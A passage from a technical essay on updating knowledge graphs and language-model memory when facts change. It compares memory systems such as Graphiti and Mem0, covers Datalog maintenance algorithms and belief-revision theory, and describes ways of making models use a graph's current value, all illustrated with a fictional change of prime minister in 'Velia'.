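Murshed's larger test included facts that can have several values at once, such as membership of more than one organisation. Keeping one value per fact is wrong for these. Even with perfect recognition, that policy returned 89.0% of the currently valid values in the top five results, compared with 94.0% for a policy that kept everything and favoured recent statements.

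### Graphiti, Mem0, LangMem and ERASE in use

Murshed ran three released systems, and a reconstruction of ERASE, on 150 of the test facts. Unless the table says otherwise, Qwen2.5 made the systems' decisions. It also answered every question, without seeing dates. The first column reflects what the returned text says:

| System | First result current | Old and current versions in top five | Answers correct |
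|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% |
| LangMem | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% |
| ERASE | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% |

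Graphiti was good at recognising superseded facts, which is the difficult part. The sentences contained 179 supersessions, and it marked 157 facts as no longer valid. Its default search did not use these marks, so it returned ended facts alongside valid ones. For 96 of the 150 questions, an ended fact ranked above a valid one. When Murshed moved the valid facts to the front, without changing the stored graph, the share of questions with a current fact as the first result rose from 34.7% to 83.3%. Graphiti has a filter for valid facts, but a developer has to switch it on. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) similarly criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval.

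Replacing Qwen2.5 with GLM-4.6 inside Graphiti left the default score at 34.7%, since a better model can't help if the search discards its decisions.

Other tests show that marking can fail too. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran Graphiti on 385 cases designed to make memory systems fail. Graphiti passed 24% of those with time qualifiers and 13% of those where a paraphrase replaced an earlier fact, partly because it turns text into short links and loses wording that the questions depend on. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), treating facts differently by type reduced Graphiti's stale answers from 18% to 8% over 516 questions. An ordinary Graphiti link doesn't distinguish an appointment, which expires within days, from a lasting trait, which may never change.

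Mem0's results depended on the version. The older release, 0.1.118, made 149 updates and 31 deletions. Some updates gave a memory the new fact's label but left the old text in place, so checking only the labels would have given a score of 91.3% instead of 57.3%. The newer release, 2.0.11, no longer has the update step that developers may have read about. It adds new facts without comparing them with stored ones, and it turned 329 sentences into 857 memories without updating any.

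LangMem worked fairly well with Qwen2.5, but GLM-4.6 combined the separate facts into career histories, which contained the right answer along with several wrong ones. GLM-4.6 also added facts from its training, including a team that the cyclist Peter Sagan joined after the period the sentences covered. That fact was true, but no source in the store supported it. In a curated graph this would be a serious fault, because an editor could not trace the fact's origin.

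ERASE with GLM-4.6 gave the best answers of any system in the table. With Qwen2.5, it deleted facts unrelated to the new sentence. For example, news of Okoro's appointment could lead it to delete the fact naming a neighbouring country's prime minister. For 13.3% of the facts, no version appeared in the results, compared with 1.3% for GLM-4.6. Murshed's reconstruction deletes facts, whereas the original method can mark them false, which would at least make such mistakes reversible. With short names, the share of first results that were current fell to 71.3% even with GLM-4.6, because the old fact was often not among the five neighbours it examined.

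The evidence on these four systems is thin, with only 150 facts, one model answering the questions, and sentences that all came from English templates. Murshed also left out explicit corrections and statements that may or may not replace an earlier one, which are common in news. Current models would probably make fewer mistaken deletions than Qwen2.5, but the faults in Graphiti's search and Mem0's newer release are in the software around the model.

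### Can the model pick the newer fact?

If a prompt contains both versions of a fact and shows which is newer, a capable model ought to choose correctly. Several groups have tested this on FactConsolidation, a task from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025). The model receives a numbered list of facts, with instructions that a higher number means a newer fact. Many of the newer facts are false in the real world, so that the model can't answer from its training.

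Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, built two prompts for each of 74 questions. Each prompt contained four statements, one of which gave the newest value. In the first prompt, the other three statements were unrelated. The second prompt replaced one of those three with the obsolete value. This reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 44.6%, and that of the larger and newer Qwen3-14B from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the model answered with the obsolete value.

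Qwen2.5's accuracy over 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, although the newest statement was present every time.

These models were given the numbers and the rule, yet they did worse than Murshed's models did with years. The smaller model explains some of this. Another likely reason is that the obsolete value was often the one the model had learned in training. For example, one obsolete statement was that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and the newer one was that Thomas Kyd wrote it. Poikarayil and colleagues note that they can't separate this effect from the effect of the old statement itself. Murshed's facts were real, but without retrieved text the two models answered only 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly.

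The artificial test may be the more realistic one for recent news. A model trained before March 2026 has learned that Silva is prime minister, so an old statement in the prompt matches what it learned, while the new one contradicts it. Errors can therefore come from both the old statement and the model's training, and retiring the old statement before retrieval removes at least the first source.

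Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tried dividing the work. The model first listed every retrieved statement that answered the question, with its number, and a second step then chose the highest. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but the results don't support such a strong warning:

| Method, using GPT-4o-mini | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the longest list |
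|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| List the matches, then the model chooses | 76.0% | 82% |
| List the matches, then code chooses | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from making the list. Once the model had a clean list, it could nearly always pick the highest number, and using code for that step added only 2 points on average. The size of the gain is approximate because the direct method also used a different prompt and a more random setting. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, the two-step method with code got 26 right and the direct method got 29. LongMemEval's chat histories have dates but no list of numbered facts, which makes them more like real news.

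*MemTxn* (2026) reports larger gains from hiding superseded versions before the model answers. With the same prompt, this raised FactConsolidation scores by 17 to 24 points over ordinary vector search across five models. The result agrees with Murshed's finding about old versions in the top five. However, MemTxn chooses the current fact by the same rule the benchmark uses to define the right answer.

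The benchmark has a flaw that affects all these comparisons. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a simple program that keeps the last value for each key. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions. For 67 of the rest, the expected answer depended on a fact that the list had already replaced. One list says that India's capital is New Delhi and later that it is Grosseto, but the answer key for one question still uses New Delhi. A system that follows the stated rule perfectly gets such questions wrong. Most of them require combining several facts, so low scores on multi-fact questions are a poor measure of whether a system can retire old facts. Poikarayil and colleagues used only single-fact questions, where the problem is rare.

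### When two reports conflict and neither is clearly newer

All these methods assume that the system can identify which value is current. On 15 March, one Velian newspaper might name Okoro as the new prime minister while another names the finance minister. If the system always accepts the latest report, its answer depends on which article it reads second.

*MoM* (2026) tests this situation with two reports that place the same object in different locations, followed by a check that settles which is correct. Over 140 trials, Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of its graphs. Its answers were right half the time before the check, no better than guessing, and only 39.3% of the time after it. MoM's own method recorded both candidates, alerted the user to the conflict, and chose one when the check arrived. After the check, it was right 97.9% of the time. A system that stored the raw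 text usually detected the conflict, but was right only 57.1% of the time after the check, because the model had to resolve the conflict again for every question.

A system that waits before replacing a fact gives fewer definite answers. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares the latest-wins rule with one that can leave a conflict open. The second rule reduced wrong overwrites by 67.8% on a set of questions with answers from several providers and by 45.3% on artificial agent memories, but it decided fewer cases. When the fact is who leads a government, a short delay seems better than publishing the wrong name.

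The store also needs a way to record that a decision is pending. *LatticeMind* (2026) ranks competing values by evidence and then by date, calls a language model only to break ties, and labels the losing value as either superseded or contested. Velia's editors could use the same distinction. Both newspapers report that Silva has left, so the editors can enter her end date at once. They can keep the two names for her successor marked as contested until the government publishes the appointment.

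## Recomputing the conclusions that rested on the old fact

The editor's update of 20 March makes Okoro prime minister in the graph, but the graph still has Silva as chair of the security council. The software had worked out the council's membership in advance from Velia's two rules. Split so that each has a single conclusion, they become three:

- The head of government chairs the council.
- The head of government is a member of the council.
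- The leader of any Velian party is a member of the council.

Datalog is the standard language for such rules. One rule's conclusion can be a premise of another rule, or of the same rule. The software applies the rules to the stored facts, then to the results, and stops when nothing new appears. Keeping all the results in the store is called materialisation, and it can make the store much larger. In *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited*, Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2019) applied 5,936 rules to DBpedia, which grew from 387 million facts to 644 million. Claros, a catalogue of archaeological artefacts, grew from 19 million facts to 533 million.

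If *E* is the set of stored facts and Π the set of rules, the materialisation is mat(Π, *E*). On 20 March one triple leaves *E* (call it *E*⁻) and another joins it (*E*⁺). The store should then contain mat(Π, (*E* \ *E*⁻) ∪ *E*⁺), exactly what the software would get by starting again. Velia's council is so small that starting again is the sensible choice. On a large graph it can take an hour, so most systems try to reuse the old result. (The graph keeps Silva's triple with an end date, but these rules read only current facts, so for them ending a triple is the same as deleting it.)

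Adding a fact is easy, at least when no rule depends on something being absent. The software applies the rules to Okoro's triple and stores the resulting conclusions. Deletion is harder because a conclusion can have more than one source of support. Silva must lose the chair but keep her seat, and nothing in the deleted triple distinguishes the two.

### Counting the derivations

Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, proposed storing with each fact the number of ways in which the rules derive it. When a premise disappears, the software subtracts the derivations that used it, and deletes a fact only when its count reaches zero:

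| Derived fact | Before the update | Silva's premiership removed | Okoro's premiership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva chairs the council | 1 | 0 (deleted) | – |
| Silva is a member | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Okoro chairs the council | – | – | 1 |
| Okoro is a member | – | – | 1 |

This is quick and gives the right answer, but it can fail when a fact helps to derive itself. Suppose Silva's Civic Union governed in coalition with the Farmers' League. An editor entered the League as the Union's coalition partner, and a rule makes partnership mutual: if *x* is a partner of *y*, then *y* is a partner of *x*. The counts build up like this:

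1. The editor's triple (Union, partner, League) has a count of 1.
2. The rule derives (League, partner, Union), also with a count of 1.
3. Applied to that result, the rule derives (Union, partner, League) again, which raises its count to 2.

When the coalition breaks up, the editor removes the original triple and its count falls from 2 to 1. Since the count isn't zero, the software keeps the fact and never re-examines the other one. Each fact is now the only support for the other, so the graph will list the coalition indefinitely. Motik and colleagues compare this to a known fault in software that frees memory by counting references, where two unused objects that point to each other are never cleared.

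One remedy is to keep a separate count for each round of rule application. The editor's triple is counted in round 1, the reversed triple in round 2, and the repeat of the original in round 3. Removing the round 1 count cancels the derivation in round 2, which cancels the one in round 3, so both partnerships disappear.

### Deleting too much and restoring it

Gupta and colleagues' paper is also the source of delete-and-rederive, usually shortened to DRed, which needs no counts. To show how it works, let a further rule give every council member access to classified papers. The software then handles the change of prime minister in four steps:

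1. It removes the stored triple for Silva's premiership.
2. It removes everything that depended on that triple, directly or through other conclusions. Silva loses the chair, her seat and her access to the papers.
3. It checks whether the remaining facts still support anything it has just removed. Silva leads a party, so she gets her seat back.
4. It applies the rules to the restored and new facts. Silva's seat gives her access to the papers again, and Okoro gains the chair, a seat and access.

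DRed also handles the coalition correctly. Step 2 removes the partnership in both directions, and step 3 finds no stored fact that would restore either. But the software must hide the intermediate state from users, because a query run before the update finishes could wrongly show Silva off the council.

DRed's obvious weakness is that step 4 may have to undo much of the work in step 2. In *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation*, Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2015) deleted 100 facts from an artificial dataset about universities, which had 255 million stored facts and 2.2 billion after materialisation. Only 160 facts needed to be removed, but DRed marked 1.8 billion for deletion. It took almost two and a half hours, whereas recomputing everything from scratch took 58 minutes.

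### Looking for another proof first

The same paper introduced the Backward/Forward algorithm, which looks for other support before it deletes a fact. It works backwards from "Silva is a member" to the rules that could produce this conclusion, and finds the one about party leaders. The graph still lists her as leader of the Civic Union, so the algorithm keeps her membership and doesn't need to check her access to the papers. The only rule that could produce "Silva chairs the council" requires her to be prime minister, so the algorithm deletes that conclusion.

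A backward search could loop on the coalition, because each partnership leads back to the other. The algorithm therefore checks each fact only once, and accepts a fact as proved only if it can derive that fact by working forwards from facts still in the store. It can't derive either partnership this way, so it deletes both.

On the university data, the algorithm deleted the 100 facts in 5.4 seconds. It was much slower in one case on Claros. The Claros rules include a relation between places that applies in both directions and along chains, so if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. A group of *n* connected places then has *n*² related pairs and about *n*³ ways of deriving them. The largest group has 2,270 members, so it has five million pairs and nearly twelve billion derivations. Deleting 7,500 facts from Claros took Backward/Forward 20 seconds, because all the large groups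 stayed intact. Deleting 10,000 took 65 minutes, because one group lost a single member and the algorithm had to work through all its pairs. Relations like this, such as "belongs to the same alliance as", are common enough in political data to be worth checking for.

*Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) reintroduced counting in a form that is safe with circular rules. Each fact gets a count of the derivations that can't be part of a circle. The paper's version of DRed keeps a second count for derivations that can. If the first count is above zero, the fact will survive, so the deletion step leaves it alone. Silva's seat would keep a count of 1 and never leave the store. On a dataset of paths through a network, counting cut DRed's average time for deleting 1,000 facts from 28 minutes to under 11 seconds. Adding the first count to Backward/Forward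 cut its time on a version of the university data from 32 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

In 2019, Motik and colleagues compared the three families on real datasets, using round-by-round counting and a close relative of Backward/Forward. The table gives the average number of seconds to delete 1,000 randomly chosen facts:

| Dataset | Counting by round | Delete-and-rederive | Backward/Forward variant |
|---|---|---|---|
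| DBpedia | 24.7 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reactome (biochemistry, highly circular rules) | 15.7 | 40.6 | 0.85 |
| Claros (with related places) | 26.3 | 1,810 | 473 |

Counting by round is slow on small updates because it goes through the whole materialisation each time. For the same reason, its running time varies the least of the three methods. The running times of the other two varied so much on Claros that their averages are only a rough guide.

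The first row matters most to someone who maintains a general graph. With the kind of rules that come with DBpedia, either of the faster methods handles a thousand deletions in a fraction of a second. Both stayed faster than recomputing everything from scratch until the update removed about a quarter of the stored facts, which is far more than an election would remove. The time it takes to update conclusions is therefore a poor reason for leaving them stale. However, the tests ran on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory. Many real graphs also contain statements that two identifiers refer to the same thing, and Motik and colleagues treated these as ordinary links because reasoning with them properly raises problems of its own.

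### Storing the reasons

A count of 1 shows that Silva's seat still has support, but not what that support is. Truth maintenance systems store the reasons. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) trace these systems to Jon Doyle's 1979 system. Doyle's system marked accepted statements IN and all others OUT, and attached a list of justifications to each statement. Silva's seat would have two justifications, her premiership and her party leadership, each paired with its rule. When the premiership goes OUT, the first justification fails, but the second keeps the seat IN. The system can then show the second justification to a user who asks why a former prime minister still attends the council.

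Johan de Kleer's version of 1986 records, for every conclusion, the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it. This suits a disputed succession. On 15 March, with one newspaper naming Okoro and another the finance minister, the system would hold:

| Conclusion | Enough to support it |
|---|---|
| Okoro chairs the council | Okoro is prime minister |
| The finance minister chairs the council | The finance minister is prime minister |
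| Silva is a member of the council | Silva leads the Civic Union |

It would also record that the first two assumptions can't both hold. When the government publishes the appointment, the software drops one assumption and has nothing to recompute. Silva's seat was never in doubt. The coalition causes no trouble either, because both partnerships rest on the editor's one triple and disappear when it is removed.

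Motik and colleagues, however, consider it infeasible to store every justification on large datasets, because derivations often far outnumber facts. Claros has about 24 derivations for each fact. According to Almeida and Casals, most of the early systems ran only on toy examples. They name two fault-diagnosis systems that reached practical use, DART, which used Doyle's style of reasoning, and GDE, which used de Kleer's. They argue that today's hardware may make the old designs practical at larger scale. That seems right for a store of a few thousand offices or an agent's memory of one project. For a whole public graph, storing reasons only for the conclusions that users are likely to question would be more realistic.

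### Learning more about the world, or hearing that it has changed

The methods so far compute what follows from a given set of stored facts. Deciding which of those facts to change when new information arrives is a separate problem, and logicians have two main theories about it.

The older one is known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It starts from a set of beliefs *K* that contains all its own logical consequences, and defines three operations. Expansion, *K* + α, adds a statement α and whatever follows from it, even if the result is contradictory. Contraction, *K* − α, gives up enough for α no longer to follow. Revision, *K* \* α, adds α and keeps the beliefs consistent. It can be built from the other two by first giving up the opposite of α and then adding α:

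*K* \* α = (*K* − ¬α) + α

The theory also sets conditions that any reasonable revision should meet. For example, the resulting beliefs must include the new statement, and they must be consistent unless the new statement contradicts itself. If the new statement doesn't conflict with *K*, revision must keep every old belief.

That last condition makes sense when somebody has learned more about an unchanged world, but it can give the wrong answer when the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, treated the second case as a different operation, called update. An update takes each state of affairs that the old beliefs allow, changes it just enough to make the new statement true, and pools the results.

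Suppose a damaged document shows that exactly one of two politicians, Mara Lind and Tom Reyes, is in Velia's cabinet, but not which. The system then receives the statement "Lind is in the cabinet". It could come from a better copy of the same document, or from news that Okoro has just added Lind to the cabinet:

| What the old beliefs allow | Better copy (revision) | New appointment (update) |
|---|---|---|
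| Lind in, Reyes out | Stays possible | Lind in, Reyes out |
| Lind out, Reyes in | Ruled out | Lind in, Reyes in |
| Conclusion about Reyes | Not in the cabinet | Unknown |

The better copy settles whether Reyes is in the cabinet, but the appointment doesn't, because Reyes may have been there all along. A system that used revision for the appointment would wrongly conclude that Reyes isn't in the cabinet.

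A change of office calls for an update. In the simplest case, the graph lists one prime minister, the old beliefs allow only one state of affairs, and both operations replace Silva with Okoro as the current value. The results differ when the graph's knowledge is partial, as with Wikidata's "unknown value", or when the graph is queried about the past. The edit of 20 March both updates the graph and corrects what it held about 17 March.

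Neither theory is a ready-made procedure. Friedman and Halpern argued in *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* (1999), Herzig and Rifi compared the proposed update operations and found only two satisfactory. One of their tests concerned reports containing "or". If neither Lind nor Reyes was in the cabinet and a report says that Lind or Reyes has joined, an operation that changes as little as possible may conclude that only one of them did, even though the report is also true if both joined.

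AGM's belief sets don't distinguish stored facts from conclusions. When the system gives up the belief that Silva is prime minister, the theory therefore allows it to keep the belief that she chairs the security council. The system could also keep that belief by giving up the rule that the prime minister chairs the council. To rule out both outcomes, the designer has to supply a ranking of beliefs by importance, and Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on where to get one.

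Another of its conditions, called recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the earlier beliefs. Suppose a system removes "Silva is a member of the council" from the graph and, to do so, also removes her premiership and her party leadership. If it later adds the membership back because she sits on the council as an appointed adviser, recovery would make her prime minister again. Critics have produced many counterexamples of this kind.

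Later versions of the theory work on belief bases, which are finite sets of stored statements kept separate from their consequences. Datalog systems do the same. When a system deletes a stored triple, it keeps each conclusion only if something else supports it. Other variants let the system reject new information that looks unreliable, whereas AGM always accepts it. A graph that gets its facts from automatic extraction needs that option because those facts are often wrong.

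AGM revision in its general form is also hard to compute. Almeida and Casals describe it as co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. With a fixed set of Datalog rules, the work grows only polynomially with the amount of data, but part of the tradeoff is that plain Datalog cannot store "Lind or Reyes, but not both".

### When the rules change

Suppose Velia amends its constitution so that the president chairs the security council from 1 July 2026. The conclusion about who chairs the council changes that day, even though no officeholder changes.

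Most maintenance algorithms assume fixed rules. *ZodiacEdge* (2023) describes an engine that can also add and remove rules without recomputing every conclusion, which its developers believe to be a first. When it removes a rule, the engine has to check whether each conclusion that used the rule has other support. Deleting a fact requires the same kind of check, which is why deletions took longer than additions in a test with data on 200 wind turbines. That test doesn't show how the engine would perform on a graph the size of DBpedia.

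For a country's institutions, it is simpler to move the part that may change out of the rule and into the graph. The graph would store the triple (security council, chaired by holder of, prime minister), and one general rule would give the chair to whoever holds the office named there. The amendment is then an ordinary change of fact with a start date and an end date, which any of the methods above can handle.

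Changes to a graph's schema, which defines its classes and relations, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Motik and colleagues got their DBpedia rules by translating such definitions, so editing a definition changes the rules the software applies. Suppose a schema classes every head of government as a politician. A central banker then becomes prime minister of a caretaker government, and the maintainers drop the rule. Everyone who was classed as a politician only because of that rule has to lose the label, while a prime minister who also sat in parliament may keep it. Almeida and Casals cite work that applies AGM contraction to such repairs, aiming to lose as little as possible.

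The constitutional amendment also shows why conclusions need dates. A court may ask in 2027 who chaired the council on 1 March 2026. A store that materialises only current conclusions cannot answer directly, even if it kept the dates of Silva's premiership. A conclusion holds for the period when its rule and all its premises hold, so Silva's chairmanship runs from 1 June 2023 to 14 March 2026. A conclusion with several derivations holds whenever at least one of them does. If Silva had become party leader in 2021, she would have held her seat continuously from then until today, although one reason for it ended in March.

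*Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) extends maintenance to a rule language in which facts hold over time intervals. Its analysis of deletion resembles DRed. It defines a limit on which conclusions a deletion could affect and proves that every conclusion actually lost falls within that limit.

Some systems for fast-moving data give each fact an expiry date when it arrives, so that nothing has to delete it later. Conclusions can inherit an expiry date from their premises and lapse automatically. This would suit a council presidency that rotates on a fixed term, but Silva left more than a year before her term was due to end, so an expiry date based on that term would have come too late.

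### Conclusions drawn from an absence

Suppose another rule makes Velia's president acting head of government whenever the country has no prime minister. Because this conclusion depends on a missing fact, deleting Silva's triple adds it to the graph, and adding Okoro's removes it. Motik and colleagues point out that software therefore can't process all the deletions first and all the additions afterwards as independent steps. If it did so on 20 March, the graph would show the president as acting head of government between the steps, and a system that sends automatic notices might announce it.

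Datalog systems arrange rules in layers to keep those that depend on a fact being absent well defined. For example, they apply every rule that could establish a prime minister before any rule that depends on there being none. They reject sets of rules that allow no such order, such as a set containing a rule that makes somebody prime minister because nobody is.

The bigger risk is that the graph lacks a prime minister only because nobody has entered one. A safer rule would require an explicit "no value" statement before naming an acting head.

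Half-finished updates cause the opposite problem, an extra fact. If an editor adds Okoro as premier but forgets to end Silva's term, the rules as given produce two chairs. If the schema also allows the council only one chair, the data are inconsistent. *Incremental, inconsistency-resilient reasoning over Description Logic Abox streams* (2026) notes that counting, DRed and the Backward/Forward family cannot reason over inconsistent data. One solution is to consider every minimal repair, here dropping either Silva's premiership or Okoro's, and accept only what holds in all of them. Silva's seat holds in both because she leads a party, but the chair remains undetermined until somebody corrects the record.

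### What graphs and language-model pipelines supply

All these methods need explicit rules, and the rules in public graphs are mainly general ones. An ontology like DBpedia's can establish, for example, that a head of government is a person. A constitution or statute specifies who chairs a security council, but somebody has to turn that text into a rule. Wikidata also has constraints, but they warn editors about suspicious values rather than derive new ones.

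The methods also require a record of which facts are conclusions. Wikidata editors enter many facts by hand that a rule could have derived, and none of the three records of the American presidency is marked as the source of the others. If an editor had entered "Silva chairs the council" as an ordinary statement, DRed would remove it in step 2 and restore it in step 3, because it would count as a stored fact in its own right. A maintainer who materialises conclusions should therefore keep them in a separate layer and never import them from another graph as if they were observations.

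An editor cannot simply delete a conclusion. Suppose a graph infers that Silva sits on the council from her party leadership and a rule that party leaders sit on the council. If a newspaper reports that she has left the council, an editor could remove her party leadership, remove the rule, or record an exception. Motik and colleagues note that such a deletion has no single correct meaning, so practical systems let users change only the stored facts. A person should therefore review the newspaper's report.

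Pipelines built on language models supply even less. When a model reads that Silva is prime minister and writes that council papers should go to her office, it has applied a rule that nobody wrote down. This may explain why ERASE gave no clear gain in conversations that only implied a change. That Jane is no longer Bob's colleague is a derived fact, and the system had no rule that linked it to Bob's new job. (Whether models withdraw such conclusions without help is the subject of experiments discussed later.)

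A pipeline can still record which triples were in the prompt when the model wrote something. When one of those triples stops being valid, the software marks every text that had it in the prompt for the model to rewrite. This is a rougher form of delete-and-rederive, because it treats a text as dependent on every triple in its prompt. It will redo many texts that never used the triple, and it will miss any that relied on what the model had learned in training, because that leaves no trace in the prompt.

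When a conclusion matters, as with the address for secret papers, it is safer to have a Datalog engine derive it than a language model. The model can draft the rules from the text of the constitution (Velia's council needs only three), and a lawyer can check them before the engine applies them.

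## Making the language model use the graph's current value

By 21 March, Velia's graph lists Okoro as prime minister and shows the security council's current membership. But a language model trained in 2025 was trained on about two years of articles that call Silva prime minister. When a user asks for a letter to the prime minister, an ordinary model has no rule that makes it prefer the name in the graph over the one in its training data.

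Designs differ in how much the graph controls the answer. At a minimum, the system puts the triple in the prompt and lets the model word the answer. At most, software inserts the name from the graph directly into the answer.

### Facts in the prompt

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, measured how often a fact in the prompt loses to one in the weights. They took 400 entities from YAGO, some obscure and some famous, and replaced all the facts about each one with those of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for example, received Slovakia's population, area and leader. They then asked 1,072 questions about the altered graph, so the right answer to "Who is the leader of Bulgaria?" was Eduard Heger. (Heger had stopped being Slovakia's prime minister in May 2023, so the replacement was itself a stale fact.)

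In a test of graph retrieval, Qwen3 4B, a small open model, received all the altered triples about an entity in its prompt. It gave the graph's answer to 87.3% of the questions. Accuracy was 89% to 93% for each of the three less popular quarters of the entities but only 77.8% for the most popular quarter, whose real facts the model had probably seen most often in training. In one case, the prompt gave Bulgaria's date of creation as 1 January 1993, and the model answered 1 January 1946, which was not the real date either.

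The test is harsher than a real update. The altered facts about Bulgaria included the Slovak language and the slogan "Travel in Slovakia - Good idea", so a human reader might also have suspected a mix-up. On 21 March, a prompt about Velia would contain one new name among familiar facts. Qwen3 4B was also a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and Crespin and colleagues note that its score depends on the prompt's wording. Current commercial models would probably do better, but with this design they can still write "Silva" when the prompt contains "Okoro".

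### Facts inside the network

Some designs give the model direct access to the facts while it computes an answer. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, did this through attention, the mechanism by which each word in a prompt draws on the words before it. An encoder turns each triple into two vectors. The key represents "the head of government of Velia", and the value represents "Ben Okoro". In each attention layer, the words of the question can then draw on the triples as well as on each other. For word *n*, the layer computes:

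*y*ₙ = (Σₘ e^(*s*ₙₘ) *v*ₘ + Σᵢ e^(*w*ₙᵢ) *u*ᵢ) / (Σₘ e^(*s*ₙₘ) + Σᵢ e^(*w*ₙᵢ))

Here *m* runs over the triples and *i* over the words up to *n*. The scores *s* and *w* measure how well the keys match, and *v* and *u* are the values. The result is a weighted average, so a triple influences the answer more when its key matches the question better.

Updates are simple because no triple's encoding depends on another. To replace Silva with Okoro, the software re-encodes only that triple. The method fitted more than 10,000 triples into an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, whereas the same processor ran out of memory with more than 200 triples written out as text. A capacity of around 10,000 triples is enough for Velia's government but far too small for YAGO.

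A vector of fixed length can lose the exact wording of a value. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable for descriptions but a problem for names and numbers, so it matters when the value is an office holder's name. They also tested the method only on facts that the model couldn't have answered from its weights, such as the purpose of an invented software tool. Their results therefore don't show whether the model would use the vector for Okoro after years of training data had taught it Silva.

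Verga and colleagues tested that kind of conflict in 2020. Their model, Facts as Experts, groups triples by subject and relation, so that the key (Velia, head of government) leads to a set of up to 32 objects. It answers a question in four steps:

1. The network reads the question with a blank where the answer should go, and computes a vector **c** for the blank from the context alone.
2. It computes a second vector for the blank and uses it to find the best-matching key in the fact memory.
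3. It averages the vectors of the objects under that key into a vector **f**.
4. It mixes the two as **q** = λ**c** + (1 − λ)**f**, and answers with the entity whose vector best matches **q**.

The mixing weight λ is the model's estimate of the probability that the memory has no suitable fact. Suppose the candidates for Velia's prime minister had these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Match with **c** | Match with **f** | Combined, λ = 0.3 | Combined, λ = 0.5 |
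|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 10 | 3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Okoro | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 5.5 |

The memory contains the right fact in both cases, but the model still outputs "Silva" when λ is 0.5. The value of λ does not depend on which of the two names is newer.

To test updates, Verga and colleagues replaced every answer in a set of trivia questions, FreebaseQA, with a plausible alternative and changed the memory to match. The model gave the new answer to 30% of the questions. It did better with new facts that didn't contradict what it had learned. When the researchers hid the relevant facts during training and added them to the memory afterwards, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 48.0%. A model that had access to the facts throughout reached 56.5%. The researchers concluded that the mixing step works poorly when the memory contradicts the weights.

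*Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the published version of this work, reported 54.5% on the same kind of test, much better than the 30% that is often all people remember. The reason for the improvement is unclear, partly because the training had changed. In 2020, the researchers decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on unaltered questions, which may have favoured a model that relied on its weights. In 2021, they trained for a fixed number of steps.

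A second result from 2021 is easier to interpret. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 70.3% when the researchers also deleted every other fact that mentioned the question's subject or the old answer. So part of the problem was that facts left in the memory still pointed to the old answer. In Velia, the premiership recorded in Silva's entry could have this effect. But nobody could maintain a graph this way, because the deletions would remove Velia's capital and Silva's party leadership along with the stale fact.

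More recent designs also keep an editable store inside the network. *ExplicitLM* (2025) adds a memory bank to each layer, partly because facts such as political leadership go out of date in the weights. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) tested whether adding facts to such a store disturbs other answers. The researchers added 200 facts that the model had got wrong. The new facts took effect immediately, and almost none of the answers to 200 other questions changed. However, the researchers tested each new fact with the same question they had used to store it, so the results don't show whether the model would also answer a rephrased question correctly.

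### Lookups that write the value into the answer

A language model can't repeat an outdated name from its training data if it has to copy the name from the graph. An early model of this type, described in *Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019), copied facts from Wikidata as it wrote. At each point it chose between an ordinary word and an entity, and for an entity it could pick a relation and copy the name or date it led to. When the researchers changed Barack Obama's birth date in the graph to 21 March 2013, the model's three most likely words after "Barack Obama was born on" changed from "August", "4" and "1961" to "March", "21" and "2013". This was a single example, and the paper gives no score for a larger set of edits. Copying also doesn't ensure that the model picks the right relation. For example, it completed "St. Louis is a city in the state of" with "Oldham".

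KARLA, the system that Crespin and colleagues compared with graph retrieval, adds lookups to an existing model by fine-tuning it. With a request about Velia's prime minister, it would work like this:

1. Software finds "Velia" in the request, matches it to an entity in the graph, and adds a short description.
2. The model writes "The leader of Velia is", then a special token that stands for the relation "leader", and then the subject, Velia.
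3. The token makes the software pause the model and fetch the matching object from the graph.
4. The software inserts "Ben Okoro" and a short description of him into the text, and the model continues from there.

If the graph has no matching triple, the software inserts a failure marker instead, and the model completes the sentence from its weights.

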